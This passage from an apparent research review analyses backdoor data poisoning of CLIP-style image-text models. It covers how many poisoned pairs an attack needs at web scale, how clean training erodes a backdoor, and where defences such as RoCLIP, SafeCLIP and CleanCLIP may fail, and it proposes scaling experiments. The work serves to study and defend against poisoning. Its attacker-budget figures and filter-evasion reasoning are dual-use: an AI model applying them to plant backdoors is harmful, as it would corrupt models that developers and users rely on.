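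If the run is short compared with the time it takes to forget, so that $\delta NE$ is much less than 1, $s$ is close to $aPE$, which depends on the number of exposures but not on the dataset size. If the run is long, $s$ approaches $(a/\delta)(P/N)$, which depends only on the poison rate. An experiment on a small dataset could therefore correctly find that the number of poisoned examples matters and the poison rate does not, even though this would not hold at web scale.

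Each of Carlini and Terzis's 30-epoch runs on CC3M processes 90 million pairs, counting repeats. Radford and colleagues trained the original CLIP for 32 epochs, or 12.8 billion pairs, about 140 times as many. Forgetting that is too slow to notice in a CC3M run could be the main influence on the result of a run as long as CLIP's.

How quickly clean training removes a backdoor varies a lot between experiments. Bansal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss barely weakened a patch backdoor, but they used a learning rate 50 times lower than in pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor in Pythia faded slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text. When they fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples and then on 100,000 clean ones, the clean examples removed the backdoor almost completely.

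The formula is only a guide. In one of the Pythia runs, attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, which is slower than the steady percentage loss the formula assumes. With slower forgetting, the dataset would have to be larger before the poison rate became the main influence on attack success.

### Exposures and batches

The number of exposures to poisoned pairs equals the number of those pairs times the number of epochs, so the same number of pairs gives fewer exposures when there are fewer epochs. Many web-scale runs use each pair only a few times. If a backdoor needs 9,000 exposures, which 300 poisoned pairs provide over 30 epochs, the attacker needs 900 pairs in a run of 10 epochs and 9,000 in a run of one epoch.

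An attack may need fewer exposures. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, 100 pairs with a trigger word brought Hit@1 above 40% within two or three epochs, which amounts to 200 to 300 exposures. No experiment described here has tested whether showing a model one poisoned pair 30 times has the same effect as showing it 30 different poisoned pairs once each.

Batch size changes how many poisoned pairs the model sees at once. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the expected number of poisoned pairs per batch is 0.013 for the batches of 128 that Bansal and colleagues used, 0.10 for batches of 1,024 and 3.3 for OpenAI's batches of 32,768. The table compares a small run with what would be enough for the original CLIP under each hypothesis.

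| | CC3M, 300 poisoned pairs | 400 million, 300 poisoned pairs | 400 million, 40,000 poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1,024 | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Epochs | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| Update steps | 88,000 | 391,000 | 391,000 |
| Exposures | 9,000 | 9,600 | 1.28 million |
| Poisoned pairs per batch | 0.10 | 0.025 | 3.3 |

With 300 poisoned pairs, the large run has about as many exposures to them as the small one, but the loss is averaged over a batch 32 times as large, so each poisoned pair should have much less influence on the update. The constant-count hypothesis can hold only if something makes up for this. A higher learning rate could make up for some of it, and so could an optimiser such as AdamW that rescales the updates.

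With 40,000 poisoned pairs, nearly every batch contains at least one, and often several with captions about bananas. The contrastive loss treats each of those captions as wrong for the other patched images, so the poisoned pairs partly counteract each other. Souly and colleagues also found that their attack needed more poisoned examples when they packed them densely into batches, and they suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. But 10% to 50% of the examples in those batches were poisoned, so the effect may be negligible at a share of 0.01%.

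### Other changes that come with scale

Larger encoders appear to be easier to backdoor, at least up to about 30 million parameters. Carlini and Terzis never managed to backdoor a model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million the result varied from run to run, and with 30 million the attack worked every time. Web-scale models are usually larger still, but the z-score had almost reached its ceiling at 30 million, so the experiment can't show whether the trend continues. Architecture can also matter more than size. Huang and colleagues found that most triggers worked less well on a ViT-B/16 than on the smaller ResNet-50.

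A dataset of 400 million pairs contains far more real images of bananas than CC3M, which could help or hinder the attacker. More clean pairs should make the text embedding of "banana" more stable, which helps the attacker. But a large batch will also contain real banana photographs that compete with the patched dog image for captions about bananas. If curation limits how many pairs each concept can have, the effect is even harder to predict.

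A lower learning rate makes poisoning harder. When Souly and colleagues reduced it 16-fold while fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. They saw a much smaller change when they increased the data a hundredfold. If a study changes both learning rate and dataset size, researchers could easily mistake one effect for the other.

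*The loss function.* Some newer CLIP-style models use a sigmoid loss, which treats every combination of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sig}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-y_{jk}\left(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau+b\right)}}$$

Here $N$ is the batch size, $y_{jk}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for a mismatch, and $b$ is a learned offset. In the ordinary loss, training pulls a poisoned image towards its caption with a strength that depends on how well the other captions in the batch fit the image. In the sigmoid loss, the strength depends only on the pair itself, so batch size might matter less. None of the experiments described here used this loss, and it is unknown whether it makes poisoning easier or harder.

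### Do the defences extrapolate?

A filter has to be much more thorough if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share of the dataset. Suppose an attacker plants 40,000 pairs in a dataset of 400 million, and the model is as easy to poison as the ones Bansal and colleagues trained, where 75 pairs in CC3M were enough. If the share matters, the filter can miss up to 10,000 pairs before the attack is as strong as it was on CC3M, so catching roughly 75% is sufficient. The filter can miss only 75 pairs if the number matters, which means catching 99.8%.

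A larger dataset should not make the outlier scores less reliable, because Huang and colleagues compute them within random batches, and at a fixed poison rate the batches look the same whatever the dataset's size. With only 300 poisoned pairs in 400 million, a batch would almost never contain two, which should make each one stand out more. But the scores depend on a model that has learned the trigger. If a team saves compute by training that model on 3 million of the 400 million pairs, its sample will contain about two of the 300 poisoned ones, probably too few for the model to learn the trigger.

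Some RoCLIP and SafeCLIP settings don't carry over directly to larger datasets. If RoCLIP's caption pool stayed at 2% of the dataset, it would grow from 20,000 captions for a million pairs to 8 million for 400 million pairs, and RoCLIP has to search the pool for every image whose caption it replaces. A smaller pool would take less compute to search, but nobody knows whether the method's success depends on the pool's share of the dataset or on its number of captions.

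SafeCLIP has a similar problem, because even one slow contrastive pass might be too long at web scale. In SafeCLIP's tests, a second pass let far more poison into the safe set, and a single pass over 400 million pairs involves about six times as many updates as one over CC1M. The pass could be limited to a set number of updates, but then the model would see only part of the data before SafeCLIP sorts all of it.

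Only Bansal and colleagues measured repair after training across dataset sizes. They applied CleanCLIP to the three models that were each trained with 1,500 poisoned pairs. After the repair, the attack success rate was 24.66% for the model trained on 500,000 pairs, 10.91% for 1.5 million and 7.7% for 3 million. They conclude that a lower poison rate makes the backdoor easier to remove.

These figures appear to exaggerate the trend because they mix two settings. The 24.66% comes from a weight of 1 on the self-supervised loss, while the 7.7% matches the paper's result elsewhere for a weight of 8. With a weight of 1 at both ends, attack success falls from 24.66% to 10.46%, and with a weight of 8 it falls from 14% to 7.7%. However, each size has only one model, and the model trained on more data was also better trained. Fine-tuning with labels removed the backdoor at every size, leaving attack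 success at 0.24% or less.

If the trend continued, CleanCLIP would work even better on a model pretrained on a poisoned dataset of 400 million pairs. The repair of OpenAI's CLIP, which left an attack success rate of 17%, cannot confirm this because the backdoor was added by fine-tuning at a poison rate of 0.3%, not during pretraining.

### An experiment that would decide

The most important test is whether 300 poisoned pairs still work in a dataset of more than 3 million pairs. It requires training sets drawn at random from one web-scale list, so that they differ only in size. Carlini and Terzis report about 100 GPU-hours to train a model on CC3M for 30 epochs. Huang and colleagues report about the same, and 400 GPU-hours for CC12M. These figures come to about 33 GPU-hours per million pairs.

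| Pairs | Poisoned pairs | Poison rate | Models | GPU-hours | If the rate decides | If the count decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 75 | 0.0025% | 8 | 800 | fails | fails |
| 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 8 | 800 | works | works |
| 12 million | 300 | 0.0025% | 8 | 3,200 | fails | works |
| 48 million | 300 | 0.000625% | 4 | 6,400 | fails | works |
| 48 million | 1,200 | 0.0025% | 4 | 6,400 | fails | works |

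The first three rows take 4,800 GPU-hours, about half of what Carlini and Terzis used for their main backdoor results. If the attack worked in 7 of 8 models in one row and 1 of 8 in another, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. The last two rows would help detect an intermediate $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the attack would need 600 pairs at 12 million and 1,200 at 48 million, so 300 would fail at both sizes and 1,200 would be just enough at 48 million.

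The design needs one count that mostly fails at 3 million and another that mostly works. Counts of 75 and 300 suit Carlini and Terzis's recipe with a patch in a fixed corner, but 75 would already succeed with Bansal and colleagues' recipe. A pilot with two models at each of five counts would take 1,000 GPU-hours and find suitable values. In each eight-model row, every model should have its own seed and target class. All rows should use the same eight targets, though the four-model rows can use half of them. Besides the success rate, the team should record how far the target class scores above or below the best other class for each triggered image, because this margin keeps changing after the success rate reaches 0% or 100%.

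The rows in the table keep the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs constant. Two additions would help to explain the result:

- Eight models could train on 12 million pairs with 300 poisoned ones for 7.5 epochs instead of 30. This gives 2,250 exposures, the same as 75 pairs in CC3M, and costs 800 GPU-hours. If the attack works after 30 epochs but not after 7.5, the number of exposures or the length of training matters as well as the count.
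- Eight models could train on CC3M with 300 poisoned pairs that the team removes halfway through. The decline in the second half would measure how fast CLIP forgets a backdoor at the learning rates used in pretraining, for another 800 GPU-hours.

Training a single model on 400 million pairs would take about 13,300 GPU-hours, less than the whole table, both additions and the pilot combined. The model could carry several backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target, using for example 300, 3,500 and 40,000 poisoned pairs. Huang and colleagues planted three triggers with several targets in one model with a 74.7% success rate, so this is feasible, though the triggers may interfere with one another. The smaller datasets should come first because one model cannot show how much results vary between runs.
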